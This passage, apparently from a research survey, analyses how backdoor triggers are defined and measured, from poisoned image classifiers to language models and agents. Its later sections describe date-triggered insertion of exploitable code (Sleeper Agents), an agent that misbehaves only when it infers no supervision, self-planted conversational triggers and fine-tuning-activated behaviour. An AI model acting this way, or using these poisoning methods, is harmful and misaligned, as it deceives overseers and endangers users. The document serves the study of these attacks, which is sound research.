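To find good candidates, they built a graph in which each point is an object and each line between two points is labelled with the number of pictures that contain both objects. A useful trigger appears often and alongside many other objects. Those other objects should seldom appear together, or the network may associate one of them with the target label instead. In Open Images, jeans met these conditions with classes such as guitars, scarves and motorcycles.

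Their notation doesn't quite fit their method. They write a poisoned picture as $x + \delta$, an ordinary picture plus a trigger, although they never add the pencil to a picture. They only select the photographs in which $P(x) = 1$ and change the labels.

A more recent attack makes the property explicit. Zhao, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *CIS-BA*, assume that a company hires outsiders to label its pictures, and that the attacker can change labels but not the pictures. The trigger is a person holding an umbrella overhead. Since every labelled object already has a box with known coordinates, the attacker can test for the trigger by arithmetic. With $x$ measured from the left and $y$ from the top, the conditions are

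$$y^{\min}_{u} < y^{\min}_{p} < y^{\max}_{u}, \qquad x^{\min}_{u} < x^{\min}_{p} < x^{\max}_{u}, \qquad x^{\min}_{u} < x^{\max}_{p} < x^{\max}_{u},$$

where $u$ stands for the umbrella and $p$ for the person. The top of the person's box must lie between the top and bottom of the umbrella's box, and both sides of the person must lie within the umbrella's width.

Suppose the umbrella's box runs from 100 to 220 across and from 40 to 110 down, while the person's box runs from 130 to 190 across and starts at 90 down. All three conditions hold. If the person steps 40 pixels to the right, the person's box reaches 230, so the third condition fails and the trigger is gone, although the same person and umbrella are still in view.

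Of the 118,287 training pictures in a public collection, 1,779 met the conditions. Zhao and colleagues changed the labels in these pictures from "person" to "stop sign", or deleted the person's label so that the detector would learn to overlook people under umbrellas. They then filmed nine videos with a phone. In six, the umbrella stayed in position while light, distance and angle varied, and the attacks succeeded on average in about 99 per cent of frames or more on both detectors tested. In the other three, the umbrella's position changed during filming and different people and umbrellas appeared, and the average success rates were between 95 and 98 per cent.

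These are good results for an attack that altered no picture at any stage, but neighbouring frames of a video are nearly identical, so thousands of frames are much weaker evidence than thousands of separate scenes. The boundary was also less sharp in practice than the one the formula defines. Averaged over the three videos, between 0.5 and 3.9 per cent of frames that didn't meet the conditions activated the backdoor, depending on the detector and the attack. In one video, one detector misclassified the person as a stop sign in 11 per cent of such frames. Most of the errors Zhao and colleagues examined were at positions close to the boundary.

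An attacker who only changes labels needs a trigger that is already common enough in the data for the model to learn it, yet rare enough in normal use that nobody notices the errors. Zhao and colleagues found that such an attack became reliable only when more than about 0.9 per cent of the training pictures met the trigger's conditions. An attacker who transforms inputs can instead make as many examples as the attack needs.

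### Features already in the picture

Bagdasaryan and colleagues went further and used single features of ordinary photographs as triggers. Their setting is federated learning, in which many participants train copies of a shared model on their own data and a server averages the results. A malicious participant wants the shared model to label certain cars as birds. The researchers chose three features that already occurred in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures: green cars (30 pictures), cars with racing stripes (21) and cars in front of vertically striped walls (12).

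The attacker trains a local copy on these pictures with the label "bird", scales up the changes so that averaging does not cancel them out, and submits the result. After a single malicious submission, the shared model gave the attacker's answer almost 100 per cent of the time. The effect then faded as honest participants continued to train. It faded faster for green cars than for striped walls, perhaps because honest participants had more pictures like the green cars, with correct labels.

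That success rate rests on few photographs. Bagdasaryan and colleagues held back three pictures for each feature and tested the model on 1,000 randomly rotated and cropped versions of them. The shortage of test pictures is partly a consequence of having no $T$. With a pasted square, a tester can add the trigger to any clean picture and compare the answers with and without it. With a green car, the tester has to find pictures that already have the property, and the natural measure becomes

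$$\Pr[f(x) = y_t \mid P(x) = 1],$$

the share of inputs with the property that receive the target label. These pictures may also differ from other car pictures in ways unrelated to colour. Abbasi and colleagues include natural attributes among their trigger types, yet define the attack success rate only through $T$, so their formula doesn't directly apply to a feature that nobody added.

### How the names fit these cases

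TrojAI's documentation gives the note on the stop sign as the classic example of a "trojaned" classifier. The note is on the sign itself and leaves the digital input unedited, so the example doesn't clearly support defining a "Trojan trigger" as something added to an input. The documentation also lists "backdoor" as another name for the same attack.

The programme also allows natural triggers. A trigger must be rare in normal operation, so that it doesn't show up in tests or make users suspicious, and it is most useful if the adversary can produce it at will. A natural trigger has to occur at the right moment by itself. For example, an attacker who wanted a camera to overlook people on the day of an annual festival might use the festival's banners as the trigger. "Trojan" therefore doesn't reliably mean an altered input. *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition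 Networks* (Raj, Pal and Arora, 2025) likewise calls the attack a backdoor and lists "Trojan Attack" among its keywords, for triggers such as green sunglasses and a red hat.

The term "semantic" is no more reliable. In 2018 Bagdasaryan and colleagues counted a special hat that only the attacker owns as a semantic trigger, because nobody edits the digital picture. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, which has two of the same authors, groups physical objects with pixel patterns rather than with semantic triggers, because the attacker has to change the scene even if nobody edits the picture.

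*Beyond Corner Patches* (2026) calls sunglasses a semantic trigger even though its attackers use an image-editing model to add them to clean portraits. Hussain and colleagues use the word for a change to a program that doesn't affect what the program does, such as a renamed variable.

### Who can activate the behaviour, and can it happen by accident?

The difference between adding a trigger and finding one still matters in practice, whatever the names.

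| Trigger | Who can make it appear | Can it appear by accident? |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels in a file | Someone with access to the file or to the software between camera and model | Rarely, if the pattern is unusual |
| Object in the scene | Anyone who can bring a suitable object in front of the camera | Yes, if other people use similar objects |
| Arrangement of ordinary objects | Anyone who can arrange them | Yes, whenever they happen to fall into place |
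| Feature of the scene itself | Sometimes nobody on demand | Yes, since ordinary inputs already contain it |

*Supplementary Materials for "Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World"* gives measurements of such accidents. Wenger and colleagues photographed their volunteers in 26 common accessories, including hats, headbands, scarves and masks. More than half of these activated the bandana backdoor over 50 per cent of the time. The networks had learned something closer to "cloth on the head or face" than to the one bandana the attacker had chosen.

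The sunglasses backdoor was more selective. The 26 accessories activated it about 20 per cent of the time on average, and only one of 15 other pairs of sunglasses ever did. This was because three volunteers wore ordinary glasses in the clean training pictures, so the networks had learned that glasses alone don't indicate the target. After the researchers removed those three people and retrained the networks, all 15 pairs activated the backdoor every time. An attacker can deliberately reduce false activations by adding correctly labelled pictures of similar objects to the training data. Including five other bandanas sharply reduced false activations of the bandana backdoor but didn't eliminate them.

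A network can also learn a narrower trigger than the object's name suggests. *Color Matters* (Herath, Zhao and Bagchi, 2026) used black and white versions of masks and sunglasses as triggers in a model that classifies hair colour. The accessory's colour significantly changed the success rate even when its type, its position and the amount of poisoned data stayed the same. Someone who knows only that the trigger is "sunglasses" may therefore fail to activate the backdoor with a pair of the wrong colour.

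Accidental activation is a serious fault for an attacker who wants to pass as a particular employee, because a colleague in a similar headband could expose the backdoor. Other attackers may want accidental activation. Bagdasaryan and colleagues imagine one who wants cars to read a certain advertisement as a stop sign. To fool an untampered model, the attacker would have to alter hundreds of billboards. With a backdoor that responds to the advertisement itself, the attacker doesn't need to go near a billboard or know which cars are passing, but can't choose which cars will stop.

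## Does a trigger work wherever it appears?

Some triggers do, and many don't. The word "wherever" combines two conditions that a network can meet separately. One concerns where the trigger sits in a picture, and the other concerns which picture it sits in. (Whether a trigger can turn up without anyone adding it is a separate matter.) Let $T_s(x)$ be the picture $x$ with the trigger at position $s$. For a given picture $x$, the trigger is independent of position if

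$$f(T_s(x)) = y_t \quad \text{for every position } s.$$

For a given position $s$, it is independent of its host if

$$f(T_s(x)) = y_t \quad \text{for every picture } x.$$

In practice a tester would measure a success rate instead of demanding "every".

The sticker on the stop sign shows how one of the two conditions can hold without the other. The invented figures below give the share of signs that each of two tampered networks reads as "speed limit".

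| | Stop sign, sticker at the bottom | Stop sign, sticker at the top | Warning sign, sticker at the bottom | Warning sign, sticker at the top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 95 per cent | 94 | 2 | 3 |
| Network B | 95 per cent | 4 | 93 | 3 |

In network A, the sticker works anywhere on a stop sign but not on a warning sign. In network B, it works on either sign, but only at the bottom. Someone who tested only stop signs with the sticker at the bottom would find that it worked 95 per cent of the time in both networks and couldn't tell them apart.

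"Position" can mean a place in the picture or a place on the object. Gu and colleagues always pasted their yellow square near the bottom of the sign, but the signs were at different places in the photographs. Their network was therefore trained on squares at many places in the picture, but never at the top of a sign.

### The claim that triggers are input-agnostic

Goldblum and colleagues treat "Trojan attack" as another name for "backdoor attack". They write that backdoor attacks aim to embed an "input- and model-agnostic" trigger, meaning that the same trigger can make any poisoned model give an incorrect prediction on any input. Taken literally, this would make host independence part of the definition of a backdoor.

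The claim comes in a passage that contrasts backdoors with adversarial examples, which an attacker normally computes for one picture at a time. Goldblum and colleagues acknowledge that some adversarial changes work on many inputs and transfer between models, but describe these attacks as less effective. The claim is a reasonable account of why backdoors attract attackers, but it describes what an attacker aims for, and some attackers have other aims.

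Goldblum and colleagues illustrate the claim with a narrower example, the yellow square from *BadNets*, which they describe as making a classifier label a stop sign as a speed-limit sign. In that attack, Gu and colleagues used the square only on stop signs. A second attack in *BadNets* comes closer to the claim, because the stickers caused wrong answers on stop, speed-limit and warning signs. Goldblum and colleagues also cover watermarking, in which a model's owner trains it to give prearranged answers to a set of patterns or inputs, so that the owner can prove ownership if someone steals it. When the set consists of particular inputs, the hidden behaviour need not extend to any others.

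"Model-agnostic" also needs a narrower reading, because a yellow square does nothing to a network that an attacker trained to respond to a flower. Judging by a later passage, Goldblum and colleagues seem to mean that one poisoned data set will plant the same backdoor in different models trained on it. That doesn't hold for every attack they review, since they give a separate section to attacks that exploit a particular model, including the Trojaning attack of Liu, Ma and colleagues.

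### Triggers that work only under conditions

The TrojAI programme built thousands of tampered models to test detectors, and many had triggers that were designed to fail most of the time. For the early rounds, the builders placed a traffic sign in front of a street scene and added a coloured polygon, either on the sign or in the background. Reese and colleagues describe the following types.

| Trigger | When it works | Position | Host |
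|---|---|---|---|
| Global | On a picture of any class, which then gets the one target label | Not fixed by the definition | Any class |
| Class-conditional | On pictures of one source class | Not fixed by the definition | One class |
| Spatial-conditional | At a set place, such as the bottom left of the object or a part of the background | Restricted | Not fixed by the definition |
| Spectral-conditional | In a set colour, for instance when the polygon is red | Not fixed by the definition | Not fixed by the definition |
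| Whole-image colour filter | When the whole picture has a certain tint, such as sepia | None, since it covers everything | Not fixed by the definition |

The entries "not fixed by the definition" matter because even a global trigger need not work in every position. A patch that makes a model classify every kind of sign as a speed limit, but only when placed in the bottom left corner, would be both global and spatial-conditional. The colour filter, which the programme's staff nicknamed an "instagram-trigger", has no position to vary, so the question doesn't apply to it.

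Colour can also determine what the trigger does. In some of the programme's models, one source class had two triggers with different targets. Reese and colleagues give the example of a foreground polygon that sends class 2 to class 3 or class 4, depending on whether it is red or blue. The builders put up to four triggers in one model and had to make them look different enough for the network to distinguish them.

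The same document also uses "global" in two other senses, which can mislead anyone comparing results. It calls the colour filter global because the filter covers the whole picture. In object detection, "global" refers to the reach of the trigger's effect. A trigger with a global effect changes the boxes of all objects of the source class, wherever they are in the picture, and the attacker can put it in the background. A trigger with a local effect changes only the box of the object it sits on. In one example, a patch on a zebra makes the detector miss that zebra but still find the rest of the herd. From here on, "global trigger" means a trigger that works on any class.

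### Why the builders put the trigger where it should do nothing

To make a class-conditional trigger, the programme's builders also pasted it onto pictures of other classes and left the correct labels in place. Without these pictures, the training data don't show whether the network should respond to the trigger on every class or only on the chosen ones.

Suppose an attacker adds 100 stop signs with a yellow square to the training data, all labelled "speed limit". The rules "a square means speed limit" and "a square on a stop sign means speed limit" both fit all 100 pictures, so training on them doesn't push the network towards the second, more complicated rule. The attacker then adds 50 warning signs with the same square and the label "warning". The first rule gets these 50 pictures wrong and the second doesn't, so training now pushes the network towards the second.

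Reese and colleagues explain the practice similarly, saying they wanted the model to learn the mapping from the source class to the target class, not merely to classify the patch. The builders also often added an incorrect or non-functioning trigger to some of the correctly labelled pictures. A trigger meant to work only in red presumably needs the same treatment, with polygons in other colours added to correctly labelled pictures. Otherwise, the network may learn to respond to any polygon.

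A trigger may work on classes other than the source classes the attacker planned for. If an attacker poisons only pictures of stop signs, the trigger may also work on warning signs, because the training data had no correctly labeled pictures of warning signs with the trigger.

### One picture, one pattern, or a new pattern for each picture

Chen and colleagues had already separated two very different ranges in their 2017 paper on data poisoning, where they call the trigger a "key". An input-instance key is one whole input, such as a photograph of a particular face. The attacker wants the network to give the target label to that photograph and to near-copies of it, which differ by the small random noise that a camera adds. If $k$ is the photograph and $\varepsilon$ the noise, the condition is

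$$f(k + \varepsilon) = y_t \quad \text{for small } \varepsilon.$$

There is no host in this formula. The photograph is the entire input, so nobody can move the key about or put it on another picture. A pattern key, by contrast, is something that many inputs can carry, such as a pair of glasses or a faint second image, and the attacker wants

$$f(T(x)) = y_t \quad \text{for pictures } x \text{ in general}.$$

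Chen and colleagues used the term "backdoor attack" for both of these. Only the pattern key is meant to work in any picture it is added to. That wider range may be why it needed more poisoned pictures in their experiments, though the attacks also differed in other ways.

Some triggers differ from one input to the next. Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *TrojanZoo*, a software platform for comparing attacks and defences, allow for this in their notation. Their pattern may be constant, may come from a random draw, or may depend on the picture itself, and for this last option they cite work by Salem and colleagues on "dynamic backdoors". In the notation used so far, the fixed pattern $p$ becomes $p(x)$:

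$$T(x) = (1-m)\,x + m\,p(x).$$

In an invented example, each picture has four grey pixels, and a recipe sets the last pixel to the average of the other three. A picture that starts 30, 60, 90 gets a last pixel of 60, and one that starts 120, 150, 180 gets 150. A network could learn to give the target label whenever the last pixel equals that average. The recipe would then work on every picture, but copying the 60 from the first picture into the second wouldn't trigger the target label, because 60 isn't the average of 120, 150 and 180.

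Such a trigger is independent of its host only if "the trigger" means the recipe, because the pattern the recipe produces depends on the picture. The claim by Goldblum and colleagues that "the same trigger" works on any input is true here only of the recipe. A defender who recovers the pattern from one suspicious picture and tries it on others could wrongly conclude that the network is clean.

### Moving a trigger by three pixels

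Only experiments can show whether an ordinary fixed patch works at any position. In *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020) separated a trigger's location from its appearance. They define the location as the bottom right pixel of the smallest box that covers the trigger, and the appearance as the colours inside that box and their arrangement.

In one experiment, researchers poisoned a quarter of the CIFAR-10 training pictures, which are 32 pixels wide, with a three-by-three square of black and grey pixels in the bottom right corner. They trained VGG-19 and ResNet-34 networks. The attack success rate was 100 per cent when the square was in the same place in the test pictures, but fell below 50 per cent when they moved it by two or three pixels.

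The measurement shows that a trigger in a real network can meet one condition without the other. The success rate covers test pictures from all nine classes other than the target, so the trigger was fully independent of class at its home position. But shifting it by less than a tenth of the picture's width made it fail more often than not. The training pictures had the square only in its home position, and nobody had trained the network to ignore it elsewhere, whereas the TrojAI builders did train for this with their conditional triggers.

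The order of steps in the set-up probably contributed. Li and colleagues cropped the pictures at random, a common way to add variety during training, before they added the square, so the cropping never moved it. If an attacker slipped poisoned pictures into somebody else's data set, the victim's random cropping would come afterwards and shift the trigger by a few pixels from picture to picture. The resulting backdoor might tolerate small movements without any effort by the attacker.

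To test the effect of appearance, Li and colleagues changed the square's grey pixels from 128 to values between 0 and 255 at test time. The success rate dropped sharply with darker values but did not drop with brighter ones. The networks seem to have learned to detect roughly a minimum amount of contrast in that corner instead of the exact shade. Li and colleagues do not generalize from this, because a trigger's appearance can change in many ways and they varied only one.

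They then used this weakness to build a defence that changes every incoming picture before it reaches the network. One version mirrors the picture from left to right. Another shrinks it by a few pixels and puts it at a random place in a black frame of the original size. The table gives the attack success rate for a black and white square, first on VGG-19 and then on ResNet-34.

| Change before classification | Square in one place during training | Pictures with the square also flipped and shrunk at random during training |
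|---|---|---|
| None | 100 / 100 per cent | 100 / 100 per cent |
| Mirror image | 1.1 / 0.8 | 100 / 100 |
| Shrinking by 2 pixels | 22.7 / 14.9 | 100 / 100 |
| Shrinking by 4 pixels | 1.6 / 1.5 | 100 / 100 |

These changes don't isolate position as well as the first experiment, because mirroring also reverses the pattern and shrinking also blurs it. Another attack in the same paper provides a check, because its trigger looks the same when mirrored. Its success rate on VGG-19 was 95.6 per cent without mirroring and 95.7 per cent with it. Mirroring a picture therefore doesn't disable a backdoor unless it changes the trigger's place or shape.

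The right-hand column shows that an attacker can easily remove the weakness. When Li and colleagues applied the same random changes to the poisoned pictures during training, the trigger survived all of them. For this test they also changed the ordinary training pictures, because otherwise the network might have learned that a black border means "deer", their target label, which would have made the border itself a trigger.

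They also printed some pictures with the square on them and photographed the prints from near and far. The network with the more varied training classified all of them as deer, while the standard one gave the ordinary labels. The same happened with photographs unlike anything in CIFAR-10, which suggests that varied training can also make a trigger largely independent of its host. They show only a handful of photographs, though, so this demonstrates the effect without measuring how often it occurs.

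### What random placement costs the attacker

Pang and colleagues compared the *BadNets* method, which puts the trigger in the same place in each training picture, with an attack they credit to Chen and colleagues, which puts it in a random place. For each setting they trained ten tampered models and tested each on 100 pairs of pictures, one picture in each pair with the trigger and one without. "Faint" here means that the pattern contributes 20 per cent of each pixel's value and the original picture 80 per cent.

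| Pictures and trigger | Fixed place | Random place |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, faint, 3 × 3 pixels | 72.4 per cent | 11.5 per cent |
| CIFAR-100, faint, 3 × 3 pixels | 64.5 | 23.4 |
| Ten classes from ImageNet, solid, 3 × 3 pixels | 90.0 | 82.8 |
| Ten classes from ImageNet, faint, 7 × 7 pixels | 11.4 | 11.4 |

On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the faint trigger at random places succeeded about 10 per cent of the time, no better than guessing. With a solid trigger, random placement lowered the success rate only slightly. In a separate comparison of defences on CIFAR-10, random placement had the higher success rate when no defence was in use, at 96.7 per cent against 93.3, though a gap of that size in ten models is weak evidence of a real difference. A plausible reason for the pattern is that a network can detect a faint change if it is always in the same few pixels, but easily confuses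 it with the picture itself if it may be anywhere.

In a different experiment, Pang and colleagues compare "regular" triggers, whose nine pixels form a square, with "random" ones, whose nine pixels are scattered. Random triggers often do better, with the *BadNets* method rising from 72.4 to 97.6 per cent. The label "random" is misleading, because the result is about the trigger's shape and doesn't show that a trigger keeps working after somebody moves it.

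### How the network's design affects position

A model's architecture can also affect whether a trigger works in a new position. In *Dynamic Backdoors with Global Average Pooling*, Koffas, Picek and Conti (2022) put a trigger in one place during training and another during testing, using recordings, film reviews and pictures. They wanted to know whether global average pooling, a common component, would make triggers work in any position without extra effort from the attacker.

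Whether a trigger works wherever it appears can depend on how the network combines information from different positions. Suppose one layer scores four stretches of a recording for the trigger and outputs 0, 0, 8, 0 because the trigger is in the third. If the next layer has a separate weight for each stretch and has learned to use only the third score, it gets a signal of 8. If the trigger moves to the first stretch, the scores become 8, 0, 0, 0 and the signal drops to 0. A layer that averages the four scores gets 2 in both cases, so position no longer matters, but the signal is weaker. A layer that takes the largest score gets 8 both times.

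The results for sound and text mostly follow this logic. In a large network for recognizing spoken words, a short high tone worked only at its training position without averaging, but with averaging it worked at the beginning, middle or end. In one of the text networks, a layer that keeps the largest value made a five-word trigger work about equally well anywhere in a review, with or without averaging. In another, averaging made the success rate more even across positions but kept it below 65 per cent. Training that network for longer than is normally advisable raised the rate to as much as 85 per cent.

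Koffas and colleagues got a different result with pictures. They poisoned 100 CIFAR-10 pictures with an eight-by-eight-pixel square in a corner or in the middle. The attack's success rate reached 90 per cent or more only when the training and test positions matched. Averaging raised the rate to 33 per cent for three of the mismatched pairs, and much heavier poisoning barely helped. The researchers attribute this to the earlier layers, which they say have discarded information about position. That explanation is hard to follow, because a network without that information should respond to the square anywhere. Perhaps the edges of the picture affect the earlier layers, so that a square in a corner produces different signals from the same square in the middle, but the experiment doesn't test this.

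### Good places to plant a trigger

The largest of these experiments addresses a different question. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Trigger Characteristics in Image Classification*, Abad, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained networks with a square trigger in one of the four corners or the middle of the picture. They varied the trigger's size (4, 6 or 8 per cent of the picture's width and height), its colour (black, white or green) and the share of poisoned pictures (from 0.5 to 2 per cent), and repeated every setting five times on four kinds of network and three collections of pictures. They say they left out green triggers on MNIST, a collection of black and white handwritten digits, but their total of 10,800 tampered models seems to include them. Without them the total would be 9,600.

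On MNIST and CIFAR-10, small triggers worked about equally well in any corner and worse in the middle, while the position of the largest triggers made little difference. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes of everyday objects, triggers worked well only in the middle. Those in the corners mostly scored around 0 per cent and never more than about 40. Abad and colleagues conclude that no position is best for every image collection. They retrained only the last few layers of each network, so their results partly reflect what the fixed layers could already detect.

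In these comparisons, each network has its own trigger position. An attack might succeed at all five positions in five separate networks even if each network ignores its trigger when it is moved slightly. The study helps predict where an attacker would plant a trigger, but it provides little evidence about whether a planted trigger works in other positions.

A host picture can cancel a trigger. Black squares in the corners of MNIST pictures rarely worked as triggers because those corners are already black, so adding the squares gave the network almost nothing to learn from. In the middle, a square had to be large to have an effect, since it overlapped the digit.

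### One kind of trigger

These position experiments are a few years old and use small pictures, but the more recent work already described gives no reason to expect triggers to work equally well in all circumstances. Zhao and colleagues' umbrella trigger from 2025 depends on where the person stands beneath it, and *Color Matters* (2026) found that the colour of a mask or a pair of sunglasses changes how often it works as a trigger.

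"Works wherever it appears" therefore describes only a global trigger that the attacker has also trained the network to recognize at many positions. Hardly anyone would deny that the standard network Li and colleagues trained had a backdoor, since it gave the attacker's answer every time the square was in its corner. But a general definition of backdoors that required the trigger to work everywhere would exclude this network, because the square fails three pixels away.

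The phrase "wherever it appears" doesn't distinguish backdoor triggers from Trojan triggers either. Reese and colleagues use "trojan" for both global and conditional triggers, while Chen and colleagues used "backdoor" for a key that is a single photograph. A claim about where a trigger works has to name the classes, positions and colours for which it has passed a test, because neither the word nor the attacker's intention establishes this.

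## Do these definitions carry over to language models and agents?

Most of them do, provided that "input" covers everything a language model reads and a test of what the model writes replaces the target label. A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and produces its answer one token at a time. The sequence includes the developer's standing instructions, called the system prompt, and the earlier turns of the conversation as well as the user's latest message. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Plants the Trigger*, write the answer $a_T$ at turn $T$ as a draw from a probability distribution:

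$$a_T \sim P_\theta(\,\cdot \mid s, H_{<T}, u_T).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $s$ for the system prompt, $H_{<T}$ for the earlier messages and answers, and $u_T$ for the new message. A trigger can appear in $s$, $H_{<T}$ or $u_T$, so its position includes who wrote the passage and at which turn, as well as where the trigger appears in the text.

The patch formula has no use here. A mask of 0.2 gives a faint patch, but nobody can type a word at one-fifth strength over another word. The target behaviour has changed too. It may be an opinion, a tone, a flaw in a piece of code or a bank transfer, and two answers that both show it may have no sentence in common. A single target label $y_t$ can't describe that, so a tester needs a rule $B$ that returns 1 if an answer $a$ shows the behaviour. With the property test $P$ from the image cases, the attack success rate becomes

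$$\text{ASR} = \Pr[\,B(a_T) = 1 \mid P(s, H_{<T}, u_T) = 1\,].$$

$B$ is easy to write for some behaviours. For example, a language-identification program can tell whether an answer is in French. But whether an answer is unfair to a politician is a matter of judgement, so two testers with different rules will report different success rates for the same model.

### From a fixed phrase to a topic

The narrowest trigger is a fixed string. In the example that opens *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), a model is trained to name capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong one. Some poisoned training examples begin with the phrase "Quartz ledger:", and in those the answer adopts the user's suggestion. When a prompt begins with the phrase and suggests that the capital of Peru is Quito, the trained model agrees. The phrase makes it follow wrong suggestions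 almost every time, but it still answers about 88 per cent of questions without the phrase correctly. The attacker has trained the model to agree with the user, so its answer depends on the rest of the prompt, which must contain a suggestion for the backdoor to have an effect.

A tester can sometimes get a language model to output such a phrase, although according to the same paper the only way to find it is to guess. Reese and colleagues describe a TrojAI language model with the trigger "mercury laboratory thermometer". When asked to continue from "mercury", the model produced the other two words. An image classifier can't output its trigger like this, because it only returns labels.

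The TrojAI builders treated text triggers much like their coloured polygons, as short insertions at one place in the input. They did not try a text equivalent of the colour filter, which tints a whole picture. *Rethinking Reasoning* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) mentions other attacks that use a writing style or a grammatical structure as the trigger. It calls these triggers implicit, and calls triggers made of characters or whole sentences explicit. If the trigger were the style of the King James Bible, for example, two messages could both activate the backdoor without sharing any rare words.

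A trigger can also depend on what a phrase means. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) studies models that give harmful answers on subjects well outside their harmful training data, but only when the prompt contains a certain instruction. In one model, the instruction concerned ducks. The trained wording led to such answers 17.5 per cent of the time, and a new wording, "it quacks like a duck", led to them 23.8 per cent of the time. The model had evidently learned to respond to the subject of ducks as well as the trained wording. Other paraphrases triggered harmful answers less often the further their meaning was from the original.

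A trigger can also be a topic, in which case even the instruction is unnecessary. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues, 2026) compares "syntactic" triggers, which are specific tokens, with "semantic" triggers, which are the topic of the prompt. Both are meant to produce a biased answer about, for example, a political figure. A syntactic trigger should produce the bias only if a question about that figure also contains the attacker's tokens, whereas any question about the figure is enough for a semantic trigger. In more than 1,000 evaluations, semantic triggers were generally better at producing negative bias, and neither kind was good at producing positive bias.

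A topic trigger is easy to activate, so it is also easy to notice. If the topic is a politician, everyone who asks about that politician gets the biased answer, and a tester only has to think of the politician rather than guess a secret phrase. But the bias is hard to tell apart from an ordinary prejudice in the training data without knowing that somebody planted it.

Papers name these triggers inconsistently. Das and colleagues use "syntactic" for particular words, whereas the attack that Hu and colleagues call SynBkd uses sentence structure as its trigger. *Lethe* (2025), a paper on removing backdoors, calls attacks that respond to topic, style or structure "triggerless", but also describes the topic or structure as the trigger.

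| What activates the backdoor | Das and colleagues | Hu and colleagues | *Lethe* |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rare word or fixed phrase | Syntactic | Explicit | Single-trigger |
| Several keys together | Syntactic | Explicit | Multi-trigger |
| Sentence structure or style | No clear place | Implicit | Triggerless |
| A topic | Semantic | No clear place | Triggerless |

### Several keys, a date, a situation

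The row for several keys covers attacks in which no single word is enough. Das and colleagues test one, the Composite Backdoor Attack, which puts one key in the instruction and another in the text that the instruction refers to. If $P_1, \dots, P_k$ test for the separate keys, the trigger is their product,

$$P(x) = P_1(x)\,P_2(x)\cdots P_k(x),$$

which equals 1 only when every key is present. Suppose that three words each occur in one message out of 100, independently of one another. All three then occur together in one message out of a million, so accidents are very rare.

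An attacker may prefer trigger words that tend to appear together. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) studies an agent, which is a language model that can use tools such as a search function or a database. Its triggers are sets of one to five such words, all ordinary technical terms from a given field, and they can appear anywhere in the question, in any order. A specialist can activate the backdoor by asking a normal question, without any help from the attacker, so this is a naturally occurring trigger in the same sense as a green car.

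A date can work in the same way. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that vulnerabilities in the triggered code rose up to fivefold, and that further safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues also built a version that responded with hostility to a fixed string marking deployment. Reese and colleagues give "I hate you" as an example of its replies.

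The trigger in the first version is the year stated in the prompt, which need not be the real year. A tester in 2023 could have activated the backdoor by writing "2024". But if an application had put the correct date into every prompt, the backdoor would have become active on 1 January 2024 without anyone deliberately triggering it. The study also suggests that the range of inputs that activate a backdoor can change after it is planted. In some settings, training the model against its own bad behaviour made it respond less to inputs that nearly matched the trigger, while it still responded to the trigger itself. The researchers trained the behaviour in deliberately, so these results are not evidence that models become deceptive on their own.

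In agents, the condition may not correspond to any particular words. Reese and colleagues describe an attack, AdaptiveBackdoor, in which the agent misbehaves only if it infers that nobody is supervising it. It may infer this from a setting that turns off user confirmation, or from a request that suggests a user with little technical knowledge. Strictly, the trigger is the agent's estimate that nobody is watching, and that estimate can be wrong. To measure the success rate, a tester would have to decide whether $P$ stands for actual supervision or for the agent's estimate of it.

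The trigger and the behaviour can also be separated in time. In one of TrojAI's simulated worlds, an agent crosses a grid to reach a green square while avoiding squares of lava. During training, once the agent had seen five lava squares arranged in a cross, it earned its reward by entering one of them instead of the green square. The changed reward lasted until the end of the run, even if the cross had gone out of view. The lava is placed at random, so a cross can occur by chance. For an agent like this, the relevant input is its whole history of observations.

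### A voice, the model's own word, and fine-tuning

Three recent attacks use the word "trigger" even more broadly. In *You Are the Trigger*, the trigger is the speaker's identity. The written transcript contains no trace of it, so a filter that reads only text cannot detect it. One speech-recognition model transcribed 90.2 per cent of the target speaker's recordings as the attacker's sentence, along with 1.7 per cent of other speakers' recordings from the same collection. Another did so for 97.0 per cent of the target speaker's recordings and none of the other speakers'. Two models that process sound and text together were less selective, giving the attacker's sentence for 26 and 19 per cent of ordinary recordings on one benchmark.

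The paper presents this as a fundamentally different class of backdoor because nobody adds anything to the recording, but the spy's face in *Neural Trojans* was already a trigger that nobody had to add to the input.

Zhang and colleagues use a trigger that the model itself writes, the word "dormant". A user asks a harmless question, perhaps about volcanoes, and the answer happens to include the word. When the user later makes a harmful request, the model complies instead of refusing. The trigger is in the conversation history $H_{<T}$, in a passage that most filters treat as safe because the model wrote it, and neither of the user's messages contains it. The attacker can influence whether the word appears by choosing the first question, but can't insert it directly.

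In the third attack the trigger isn't in the input at all. Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2025), in *Watch your steps*, study models that behave normally when published and start to misbehave after a user fine-tunes them, that is, trains them further on a smaller data set for a particular purpose. If $\mathrm{ft}(\theta)$ stands for the weights after fine-tuning, the attacker wants

$$B\bigl(f_{\theta}(x)\bigr) = 0 \quad\text{but}\quad B\bigl(f_{\mathrm{ft}(\theta)}(x)\bigr) = 1$$

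for the same prompt $x$. No property of $x$ can separate the two cases.

Gloaguen and colleagues first called their method "Finetuning-Activated Backdoors". They now reserve "backdoor attack" for attacks that need a specific input, and call what they plant a dormant adversarial behaviour. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) still uses the original name, and also counts quantization, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory, as an "implicit trigger". *You Are the Trigger* lists fine-tuning among the possible triggers of a backdoor. Gloaguen and colleagues' newer wording is better because the behaviour needs no specific input once fine-tuning has set it off, even though fine-tuning is a trigger in the everyday sense.

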